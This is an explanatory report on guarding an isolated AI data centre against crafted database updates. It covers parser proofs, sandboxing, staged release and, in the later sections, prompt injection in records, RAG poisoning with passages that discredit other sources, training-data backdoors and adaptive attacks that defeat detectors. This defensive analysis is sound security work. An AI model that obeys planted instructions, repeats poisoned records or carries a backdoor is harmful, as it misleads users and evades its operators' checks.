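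Restricting the data to plain characters blocks some ways of hiding text. Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, includes invisible characters and others that reverse the direction of a line. An attacker can use them to write an instruction that a language model reads but a human inspector can't see. The checker rejects these characters because their codes fall outside the permitted range of 32 to 126. However, an instruction or a false statement in plain English still passes, and no rule about characters can prevent that.

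Splitting the text into smaller fields would leave less room for both. The organism could be a number from a fixed list, the evidence one of ten codes, and the protein's function a choice from a controlled vocabulary. Free text might then shrink from 7,500 characters to 500, or disappear. The site would lose detail that makes the annotations useful to a language model. It might reasonably keep the full text for some collections and only coded fields for others.

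### Checkers built as circuits

A checker for this grammar needs very little memory. It can store its position in the grammar in 14 bits, since there are fewer than 16,384 possible positions, and the last record's number in another 40. This is small enough for engineers to build the checker directly as a circuit.

The hardware check usually runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal wiring the buyer can configure. Each incoming byte moves the circuit from one state to the next, and any byte the grammar does not allow moves it to a state that blocks the output. The circuit has no operating system and no stored return address to overwrite, so crafted input can't load new instructions. It can at most exploit a mistake in the rules or the wiring. Glasswall describes the usual arrangement, in which software transforms the data and an FPGA verifies it. Everfox likewise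 assigns checks of data structure to hardware, but allows software to check whether the data is valid for the application that will use it.

Most FPGAs load their configuration from a separate memory chip when they start, so anyone who can rewrite that chip can replace the checker. In *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2020), Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar showed that they could break the encryption protecting the configuration of the widely used Xilinx 7-Series. The flaw is in the FPGA's hardware, so customers can fix it only by replacing the FPGA. A remote attacker could exploit it only through a connection to the FPGA's configuration port. A cautious site would leave that port unconnected and make the memory chip physically read-only, although changing the grammar would then require opening the box.

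Speed is rarely a problem. A program that examines one byte at a time might check 500 megabytes per second on one processor core, or 4 terabytes in 2.2 hours. Eight cores working on separate blocks would need about 17 minutes if the disks could supply data that fast. An FPGA that processes eight bytes per step at 200 million steps per second handles 1.6 gigabytes per second and finishes in 42 minutes. This is faster than the 1.25 gigabytes per second of a 10-gigabit diode, which matters because the checker can't signal the sender to slow down.

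Conversion takes longer. If the converter spends 100 microseconds on each record, a billion records take 28 hours on one core, or 52 minutes on 32 cores. Since the site may import the database only a few times a year, either time is acceptable, and there is no reason to simplify the rules to save time.

### Parsers that come with a proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a checker, while tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Engineers can now produce such a proof for a small parser with reasonable effort.

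EverParse, a tool developed by Microsoft researchers and their partners, produces the parser and the proof together. An engineer writes a description of the format, much like the grammar above. EverParse turns it into code in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and then translates that code into ordinary C. *EverParse* (Ramananandro et al., 2019) describes three guarantees. The parser never reads or writes outside the memory it should use. It agrees with the specification, so parsing a message exactly reverses writing it. Each message also has only one valid form as bytes, which two independent converters need for their outputs to match.

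*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy et al., 2022) describes a large deployment in the Windows kernel, where parsers from EverParse replaced handwritten code. Most of them were in the networking part of Hyper-V, the software that runs many virtual machines on one server. They covered nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols. The proofs also rule out arithmetic overflow, the error behind the repeated flaws in llama.cpp, and show that the parser never fetches the same byte twice, which prevents attacks that change the data between two reads. The new parsers increased the processor cycles spent on each byte by no more than about 2%, which Microsoft accepted on some of its busiest code.

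Hyper-V's messages contain many length fields, which researchers in language-theoretic security advise designers to avoid. EverParse weakens the case for that advice, because a proof can establish that the parser always compares each length correctly. A format without length fields is still preferable for the example update, because it has no drawbacks here and also protects later programs that have no such proof.

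Until recently, proving anything about existing software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Many had long been fuzzed, which means testing a program with huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Each existing test could show only that the inputs tried caused no crash, so the project turned it into a theorem about all inputs. Claude wrote the proofs and a separate program, Rocq, checked them, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

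EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems covering 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. The theorems show that the compiled test program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. They apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs with every library built into the program file and a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a model of how Linux behaves. The work took a few weeks. Claude failed to prove the specifications for some targets, and Anthropic published those specifications.

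The search for proofs also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several. One was in libexpat, a popular XML parser. Another was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that random testing would hardly ever produce but an attacker who reads the code could.

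An isolated site can fit its work inside these bounds more easily than most users could. The example update is far larger than 64 megabytes, but the site can restart the parser for each 4-megabyte block, and the theorem then covers all one million runs. A facility that already builds custom equipment could also run the checker on a RISC-V processor. The theorem rules out crashes and memory errors, but a library with such a proof may still accept a malformed record or store the wrong value. EverParse's agreement with a specification is therefore the stronger result for a checker.

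### What lies outside the proof

A program can match its specification and still do the wrong thing. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write down how the software should behave before an AI system can prove that it does, and that designers can't foresee everything. If the engineer types 75,000 instead of 7,500 in the example grammar, EverParse will produce a parser that accepts texts up to ten times the intended maximum length.

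Written rules make such errors easier to catch. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5 on 21 old logic bugs from a database program, an image reader and two compression tools. In each, the program broke one of its own rules without necessarily crashing. According to Help Net Security, the model found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the source code alone. When the researchers told it which rule the code was meant to obey, it found 20, and all 21 when it attempted an informal proof. Fuzzing found none without the rule and one with it. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training, which would inflate the count of 11 more than the difference between 11 and 20. A site with a four-line grammar can give every reviewer the complete rules, whereas reviewers of a PDF reader have to guess most of them.

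The software around the proved code is another gap. *Lean* is a language for writing programs and proofs together, and a programmer recently fuzzed a version of zlib, the common compression library, that came with proofs in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a buffer overflow this uncovered in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. According to jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application itself, and the only two bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. The proved code did very well, but an attacker could still have tried to exploit the overflow in the runtime.

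Most proofs about source code also assume that the compiler translates it correctly. EverParse's C code goes through an ordinary compiler, and the December tests that exposed the flaw in the eBPF verifier also found one in the Rust compiler. Anthropic's proofs don't need this assumption because they are about the compiled program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports the first proof of this kind for a complete program on x86, the processor type most servers use. The proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

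Leip's account shows how much harder the proof is for x86 than for RISC-V. Before a program's own code begins, the standard Linux library compares some pieces of text, using a routine of 316 instructions tuned for one type of processor. The equivalent RISC-V routine has 14 instructions. The x86 proof assumes a specific processor model, a kernel that grants requests for memory and no outside interference with the process. It also allows the program to crash before its main part runs. That would be acceptable for a checker, because one that never starts lets no data through.

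Even a proof about machine code assumes that the hardware works correctly. The processor may have a design fault, or a failing memory chip may alter a byte after the check. The site also has to be sure that the proved program is the one running. Caliptra is a widely supported open design for the part of a chip that verifies a machine's firmware at start-up, and Help Net Security reports a flaw in its update process that could let it run unverified firmware. An attacker who can exploit a similar flaw on the checker could get around the proof by running unverified code.

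A proof about the checker does not cover the loader, the index builder, the tokenizer or the other programs that read the records afterwards. For example, a valid sequence of 2,000 letters will overflow an index builder that reserves room for 1,000. Programmers most often make such mistakes at the limits of what the grammar allows. Staff can test these limits by generating records with the longest sequence, the longest text, an empty text and every permitted character, and running them through each later program before any real update arrives. A program that passes may still be unsafe, since a flaw may depend on an unusual combination in the middle of the range.

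## Holding and testing an update before use

A signature check establishes who supplied an update, and a grammar check establishes whether its records have the right form. Neither shows how the loader, the index builder and the model will behave when they read the update. Staff can test this by first having copies of those programs read it on expendable machines.

### From quarantine to live use

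| Stage | Evidence that moves the update on | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | The delivery is complete, and staff have copied it to storage that no live system can reach | Missing blocks, a damaged seal, a delivery nobody ordered |
| Automated checks | Every block passes the signature, grammar and content checks | An invalid signature, or converted data that breaks a rule |
| Loading on a disposable copy of the live system | All one billion records load and come back out unchanged | A crash, a mismatch, or unusual behaviour by the loader |
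| Fixed test queries | Answers match those from the previous release, except where the underlying records changed | Changes that staff can't explain, slow or missing answers |
| Waiting period | The set time passes without a warning | A warning from the supplier, another user or a newer detector |
| Limited release | Real queries produce answers that staff can explain | A wrong answer that staff trace to the new data, or a crash |
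| Full release | Two authorised people approve the complete record of the earlier stages | A gap in that record |
| Rollback, if needed | Staff suspect the live database, and the old snapshot still matches its hash | The old snapshot contains the same bad record |

Unusual behaviour is fairly easy to define for a loader, because it repeats the same few operations throughout an import. If the loader opens a network connection or starts another program, staff should stop the update and assume that an attacker controls the machine. Normal behaviour is less conclusive, since malicious code can imitate it.

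Only data should move from one stage to the next. If staff put the trial machine into service or copied its disk, they would bring along any malicious code that had taken it over. Staff should be equally cautious with the search index because it is a complicated file that a compromised index builder could falsify. The site can rebuild it inside the isolated system from the checked records.

### What the SL5 draft requires

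The SL5 standard has detailed rules for the first two stages. Thiergart and colleagues wrote them by taking controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's security catalogue, and filling in the blanks it leaves to each organisation.

The SL5 version of control AC-4, which governs information flow, requires all external data to first enter a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Staff may transfer only data that passes screening and must quarantine data that fails. The transfer mechanism must make it impossible to bypass the screening.

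AC-4(15) requires the site to examine data for "unsanctioned information" and block its transfer. The draft defines this as adversarial content and lists poisoning attempts (data that teaches a model to misbehave), jailbreak attempts (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes). The control covers everything a model could take as input, including text, images, code and structured data. Each organisation sets its own detection thresholds, with stricter ones for riskier data.

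That list does not include malformed records designed to attack a parser, although the guidance also mentions content designed to compromise data centre operations. A site that used only the list could screen every annotation for jailbreaks without checking any length fields.

Under a separate control on analysing malicious code, the organisation tracks which data it screened with which detector versions, so that it can rescan when detection improves significantly. For the example update, this could be a log with one line per 4-megabyte block, giving the block's hash, the detector version and the result. A million lines of 100 bytes take up 100 megabytes. When a better detector becomes available, staff can use the log to see whether the live database has passed only the old one.

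The document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) that Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise substantially. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, which may be why its import controls don't mention trial loading, waiting periods or rollback. It is also inconsistent about when data may leave staging. The overview requires both automated detection and human review. The controls require human review only for data the detectors flag or can't process, and only this second rule is workable for a billion records.

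The draft also requires every system with direct access to the protected weights to stay inside a closed enclave, so a trial in the staging area can't use the real model. The site needs to run one trial in the staging area with a less valuable model, then another on separate machines inside the enclave.

### Isolating the programs that read raw data

Some programs, such as the converter, have to read the supplier's original bytes. If an attacker takes one over, isolation limits what else they can reach.

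A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Malicious code that takes control of that operating system still needs a second flaw to reach the real machine. Guo and Tomlinson list this kind of escape among the threats to AI data centres. In 2015 Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw that allowed such an escape through the simulated floppy-disk controller in the widely used QEMU software. Few people needed a floppy drive by then, but on some systems the flawed code stayed active even after an administrator had disabled the drive. A staging area should use virtualisation software built without unneeded simulated devices.

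WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that was first designed for web browsers. A program in this format can use only its own block of memory and call only functions that the surrounding software supplies. A parser that isn't given a function for opening files can't open any, even after an attacker takes it over. Mozilla has used WebAssembly since 2021 to confine several of Firefox's libraries, including its spelling checker.

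A false length can still overwrite data within the sandbox and change the parser's output. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) found that such overwrites can be easier than in ordinary programs, because WebAssembly lacked some standard protections, such as guard values. The sandbox also relies on a correct compiler. In 2023 the developers of Wasmtime, a popular program for running WebAssembly, fixed a compiler error that let code reach memory outside its block.

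A separation kernel is a very small operating system core that divides a computer into compartments and controls what passes between them. The best-known one, seL4, has about 9,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code matches its specification. Further proofs show that, if the configuration is right, one compartment can't read or alter another's data. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave professional attackers control of one compartment on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They failed to break out, according to *The HACMS Program* (2017) by Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards. Like the parser proofs, the seL4 proofs assume the hardware works correctly, and they don't rule out leaks through timing.

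A separation kernel offers the strongest evidence of the three, but the site has to fit its converter into a compartment, often along with a whole copy of Linux. WebAssembly suits small parsers that the site can recompile. Virtual machines are the practical choice for a supplier's program that comes without source code. A site can also combine them, so that an attacker who escapes one layer still faces another.

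Restarting the sandbox for each block limits the damage further. A record that takes over the parser but can't escape the sandbox can falsify only the 999 other records in its block. A WebAssembly sandbox can start in less than a millisecond. Small virtual machines that take an eighth of a second to start would add 35 hours if they ran one at a time, or about an hour if 32 ran at once.

Staff can wipe the staging computers after each delivery, but Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in a computer's start-up firmware survives a wipe and even a new disk. Discarding the computers is safer, and replacing a few ordinary ones costs little if the database arrives only a few times a year. AI accelerator servers are too expensive to throw away, so they should read only data that has passed the checker. Staff can reuse an old staging computer for less sensitive work but should never move it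 into the isolated system.

### Two loaders for the same data

A loader can misread a record without crashing. To catch this, the site can load the update twice, each time with a program written by a different team. Each program then exports the database that the other one built, and staff compare both exports with the checked file. The programs swap databases because a compromised loader could store a false record and still export the true one.

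Some safety systems stop when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and which disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. An isolated site can also respond safely to a disagreement about an update by continuing to use the old database.

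A match between two loaders is weaker evidence than it seems, because separately written programs can share faults. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 student programs, two or more failed together on 1,255 of a million tests. Independent errors would have caused about 127 such failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half the faults affected more than one program. For example, several students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ.

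AI has made a second loader much easier to write, but AI coding agents share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those made no errors in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of these failures came from one geometric shortcut, which agents from several companies took in all three languages.

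These results give a rough idea of how two loaders chosen at random might perform. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs. In 918 of them (81%), at least one program never failed, so a comparison would have exposed every error the other made. In 121 pairs (11%), both programs failed on exactly the same tests, and a comparison would probably have missed all their errors. Using two languages barely changed that share. Using different agents helped a little, as the share was 9.6%, compared with 15.4% for pairs from the same agent. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) also found little benefit from mixing languages, in an analysis of 89,402 programs.

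All three studies concern accidental errors, whereas an attacker looks for an input that defeats both loaders. The closest evidence on attacks comes from *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, in which Han, Gao and Deng examined 6,340 software flaws published in 2007. They found 410 distinct application flaws that affected more than one product, but only 29 of these affected products that did the same job. They could compare the attack code for 20 of the 29, and in 14 cases the same code worked on each product. Shared flaws therefore seem rare, but the same attack often works on each product affected. The count of 29 is probably too low, because someone who finds a flaw in one product doesn't always test its competitors.

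Two loaders built on the same decompression library would share all its flaws, so the teams should compare their lists of borrowed code before they start. Even then, the site can't reliably measure how much protection a second loader adds. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates critical systems need.

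Disagreement between parsers is most useful for detecting data that is only slightly wrong. *Topological Differential Testing* (2020) scored files by how much a group of parsers disagreed on them. Valid files generally scored low, and so did badly broken ones, because the parsers consistently rejected them. Subtly faulty files scored highest, since permissive parsers repaired them in different ways. Parser warnings can also help identify bad files. *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (2022) ran 200,002 PDF files through 29 parser configurations, and the bad files produced far more messages on average.

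Before any delivery arrives, staff can also feed both loaders millions of generated records and look for disagreements. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies this method, called differential testing, to programs that read Python's pickle format. During a real import, a mismatch may have an innocent cause, because some defective processors occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. Staff should therefore repeat the load on another machine and hold the update if the mismatch returns.

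### What a sample can find

Suppose staff inspect one million of the billion records, chosen at random. If just one record is bad, the chance that it is in the sample is one in a thousand, or 0.1%. With *k* bad records, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵏ.

This chance reaches 95% only when *k* is about 3,000. If the update contained only one bad record, staff would have to inspect 950 million records to have the same chance of finding it.

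Inspecting a million records by hand, at one minute each, would take one person more than eight working years. A team could read a sample of 1,000 in a few days, but if they found no bad records, they could be 95% confident only that the whole update contains fewer than about three million bad ones.

Any check meant to stop a takeover must therefore cover every record, since one crafted record is enough. This applies to the hashes, the grammar, the comparison of the two loaders, the trial load, and the automated screening for hostile text that AC-4(15) requires for all data a model could read. If each annotation is 1,000 tokens long and a small detector reads 100,000 tokens per second on one accelerator, 100 accelerators would need about 28 hours to screen every record, which is practical for a yearly import. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would still leave 100,000 flagged records for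 somebody to deal with.

Sampling works well for faults that affect many records. If the converter drops the superscripts from 1% of annotations, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten examples.

### Test queries and limited release

For each release, staff run the same set of test queries with known answers against the old and new databases, with the model's randomness switched off, and investigate every difference. This works well for detecting a broken index or a missing group of proteins, but poorly for finding a single crafted record. If each of 10,000 queries retrieves 20 records, they reach at most 200,000 records, or 0.02% of the update.

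A separate program should request every record by number and pass it through the tokenizer and the software that assembles text for the model. At 10,000 records per second, testing about a billion records takes 28 hours. This test can expose flaws that a single record triggers, but not flaws that depend on a particular combination of record and question.

A limited release also tests the update on real questions. The site might give the new database to a few experienced biologists who would notice a strange answer. Alternatively, for a week or two, it can send every question to both databases and show users only the old database's answers. This takes twice as much computing but covers every question users ask in that time.

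An accident in July 2024 showed what can happen without this stage. CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file that specified what its security software should look for, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a rule that used a 21st field when the program supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike's validator did not detect the mismatch, and earlier tests had never used the last field. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start properly and had to be repaired by hand. It has since introduced staged releases for such data.

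### Attacks that wait

An attack can pass every trial if it does nothing until a certain condition is met. Programmers call such code a logic bomb. Data can also carry a delayed attack without any hidden code, because a malformed record may do no harm until a user's question makes a vulnerable program read it.

Dates are the easiest condition to test. Staff can copy the virtual machine that holds the loaded database and start each copy with its clock set to a different day in the next two years. Malicious code could still detect that the clock does not match other evidence, such as the dates in recent user files.

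A condition that depends on the real hardware is harder to meet in a trial. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread to many computers but attacked only when it found particular industrial controllers and motor drives, according to the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien. Gauss, which the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2012, contained a section encrypted with a key derived from the target computer's settings, so the section did nothing on any other machine. Kaspersky's researchers couldn't decrypt it to learn its purpose and asked the public for help.

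An exact duplicate of the live system would defeat some of these conditions, but it would double the hardware cost. A cheaper method is to make the live system resemble the trial. If both run the loader in the same kind of virtual machine, with the same apparent serial numbers and memory size, malicious code has fewer clues to tell them apart. Regularly restarting the live machines from a clean, read-only image also removes code waiting in memory. But a crafted record can take over the machine again the next time a program reads it, so restarts don't replace the checks.

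A longer waiting period gives other people more time to find the problem. The backdoor in XZ Utils became public 34 days after the first infected release. A site that held every release for 30 days would have installed it four days before the disclosure, while a 60-day wait would have kept it out. If outsiders take an average of six months to discover a certain kind of bad record, and are equally likely to find it on any day, each extra month of waiting catches fewer cases than the one before. Under those assumptions, a 30-day wait catches 15% of cases, 90 days catches 39% and 180 days catches 63%.

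Those figures apply only if other users can notice the attack. If a record exploits software that only one site uses, it will load normally everywhere else, and waiting gains very little. Waiting also doesn't help if every customer waits, because nobody is then using the data. The attacker can also time the attack for a later date. The data also gets older during the wait. Protein sequences can probably be held for three months, but a list of software flaws should be held for hours at most and go through the automated stages quickly.

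### Returning to the previous database

The isolated system only needs to read its reference database, so staff can store each release as a read-only snapshot. They release an update by pointing the live system to the new snapshot, and can roll back by pointing it to the old one. The switch takes seconds. Keeping three earlier releases of the example database requires 12 terabytes, which is very little for an AI data centre. The hardware should enforce the write protection, because malicious code with administrator rights could otherwise alter the old snapshots too.

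The receiver should keep the highest release number it has accepted, even while the live system uses an older database, so that it can still reject replayed updates. Staff should take the older database only from the site's own snapshots, after checking its hash. They also need a deadline for resolving the problem, because an attacker who can repeatedly trigger alarms could otherwise keep the site on an outdated list of software flaws.

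If staff suspect a takeover, they should first rebuild the live machines from clean images and check their firmware, because changing the database doesn't remove malicious code that is already running. The previous snapshot may also contain the crafted record if an attacker planted it several releases ago. Staff can search every stored snapshot for the record's hash and return to the latest one without it.

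Rolling back an update can't correct answers that users have already received. The system should therefore log which release and records it used for each answer, so that staff can tell a biologist which results to recheck.

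## Valid data that misleads the model

A record can satisfy the grammar, load identically into two databases and pass the waiting period, and still cause the model to give a biologist a wrong answer. A language model responds to a record's wording, which none of those checks controls.

The model receives the retrieved records, the biologist's question and the operator's instructions as one sequence of tokens. Developers train the model to follow some parts and use others only as information, but nothing enforces that distinction. Language models have no equivalent of parameterized queries, which keep a database from executing data as commands by passing the data separately from the query.

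### Instructions inside a record

An annotation could end with a sentence telling any AI system to describe the protein as harmless. This is a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the model complies. People already plant such instructions on public web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes a Google search of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google found pranks, but also attempts to steal data or delete files, and malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A site that imports part of Common Crawl will probably import some planted instructions too.

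*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times and at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could see the conversation leading up to the planted text and knew which action they needed. Someone planting text in a database record has to guess which question will retrieve it, so attacks through an update would probably succeed less often.

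Newer models resist prompt injection better, though unevenly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attempts matters because one update can carry many records, and an attacker can word the instruction differently in each.

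### Records that are simply false

A false record can mislead the model without containing an instruction, as long as the search finds it and the model repeats it instead of the correct records beside it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) added five false passages per question to a collection of 2,681,468, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. Search software typically converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers and picks the closest matches, so a passage that begins with the expected question will nearly always come up. Because that passage competes only with others on the same subject, adding a billion records about other proteins gives little protection.

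*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of false passages to one per question. The passage claims that many older sources are wrong and that the latest data confirms the false answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also presents its false passage as an update to existing knowledge. This disguise is well suited to attacks on an isolated system because staff import updates to replace older statements.

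The software around the model makes a large difference. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, added one false passage per question to 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and asked 921 questions. Every system used the same model, GPT-5-mini. For each system, the table counts only the questions it had answered correctly before the attack and for which the false passage reached it.

| How the system uses the database | Fooled by a plain false passage | Fooled by a passage that discredits other sources |
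|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| The model searches as often as it chooses | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten copies of the model debate, each with one passage | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| The model writes code to compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The debating system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with a clean database, so its figures may not apply to a better version. Korn could not tell whether the last system did best because it compared passages carefully or because the false passage was heavily outnumbered. Both explanations require the database to contain many correct passages. The experiment used only questions for which the search found a correct passage. An obscure protein may have only one record, and that record may be the false one.

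### When the update also trains the model

Looking up text in a reference database doesn't change the model's weights, but some sites will also want to train the model on the database, perhaps to teach it new terminology. Crafted text can then plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to work on every size of model tested. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document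 contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents. For the largest models, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Producing gibberish when triggered is easy to measure but does little harm. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when it made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and commercial models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters. The figure of 250 therefore does not reliably predict how many documents an attacker would need, but the experiments are good evidence that a huge dataset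 does not dilute the attack.

In the example update, 250 records would be one in every four million. A random sample of a million records would have only a 22% chance of including even one, and the inspector would still have to recognise it. A site can avoid this risk by never training on updates. If it does train on one, it should treat the result as a new model, test it from the beginning and keep the old weights.

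### Mistakes that nobody planted

Public databases contain many false records that no attacker planted. *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) reports 2,161,746 contaminated entries in GenBank, found by searching for matching sequences in organisms too distantly related to share them. Typically, DNA from bacteria or a laboratory worker gets into a sample, and software assembles it into the wrong organism's genome. The resulting record is correctly formatted, and its submitter believes it is accurate.

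These errors spread into protein databases. *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins* (Breitwieser, Pertea and colleagues, 2019) traced 3,437 protein entries to human DNA that gene-finding software had read as bacterial genes. The same stretches of human DNA had contaminated many genomes, so the false proteins matched one another and looked like real protein families.

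NCBI has since cleaned its curated collection, RefSeq, much more thoroughly than GenBank. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that NCBI used to screen 1.6 million GenBank genome assemblies. The tool found contamination in 0.16% of the bases, half of it in 161 assemblies. NCBI then reduced the detected contamination in RefSeq to 0.01%. GenBank is an archive of what researchers submitted, so NCBI has less freedom to correct it. A supplier can take sequences from RefSeq where possible and screen the rest, but the tool can't check whether an annotation is true. Honest errors also make an attack harder to recognize, because anyone who finds a planted record will probably take it for another mistake.

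### How well detectors work

Thiergart and colleagues call the best available defences against hostile content "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They list whether reliable detection is feasible as an open question and tell organisations to fund research on it. As evidence they cite two surveys from 2018. These predate today's language models, but newer experiments support the paper's conclusion.

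*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Four were detectors meant to recognise prompt injections. The attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Combining detectors did not solve the problem. The attacking program used each detector's confidence score to improve its next attempt. An isolated site gives no such feedback, so keeping its choice of detector secret gives some protection, at least until an attacker learns which one to buy and practise on. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

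False statements are harder to detect than instructions because they can read exactly like true ones. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduced a filter called RAGuard and reported that it remained highly effective after GPT-4 or human annotators reworded the false passages. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rebuilt RAGuard and found a weakness in the usual test: the standard attack begins each false passage with the target question, which gives a filter an easy clue. When they deleted the question and changed nothing else, the search still found 93% of the passages, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. RAGuard also blocked about 6% of honest passages.

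That test used only 40 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the problem extends beyond one filter. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations and found that 12 gave no false alarm rate for the setting the filter would actually use. They also built their own detector, and an attacker who targeted it got 97.7% of poisoned documents through.

RAGuard compares passages with the user's question, so it would have to run inside the isolated system at every search; staff can't run it beforehand in the staging area. If each search returns ten legitimate records and the filter has an independent 6% chance of wrongly blocking each one, nearly half of all searches will lose at least one legitimate record. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a detector that examines only the wording relies on something the attacker controls completely.

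### Removing the text or marking it

Replacing free text with coded fields is the surest defence against prompt injection, although an attacker can still submit the wrong code. To lose less detail, the site could keep Swiss-Prot's prose and reduce all other records to codes. Swiss-Prot's entries would make up about 0.06% of a billion records, so the site could screen them far more closely. Its curators also write or check the text, which makes it harder for an outside submitter to insert a sentence.

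Marking the retrieved text as data takes far fewer resources. Spotlighting, for example, uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Nasr and colleagues found that a fixed set of known attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training a model to ignore instructions in data did no better in their tests. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which is trained this way, and adapted attacks 96%. The low rates for Claude Opus 5 suggest that developers have since made progress, but those rates come from at most 15 attempts, and an attacker with years to prepare can make many more.

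### Limiting what the model may do

If the model follows a planted instruction, the damage depends on what the surrounding system lets it do. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

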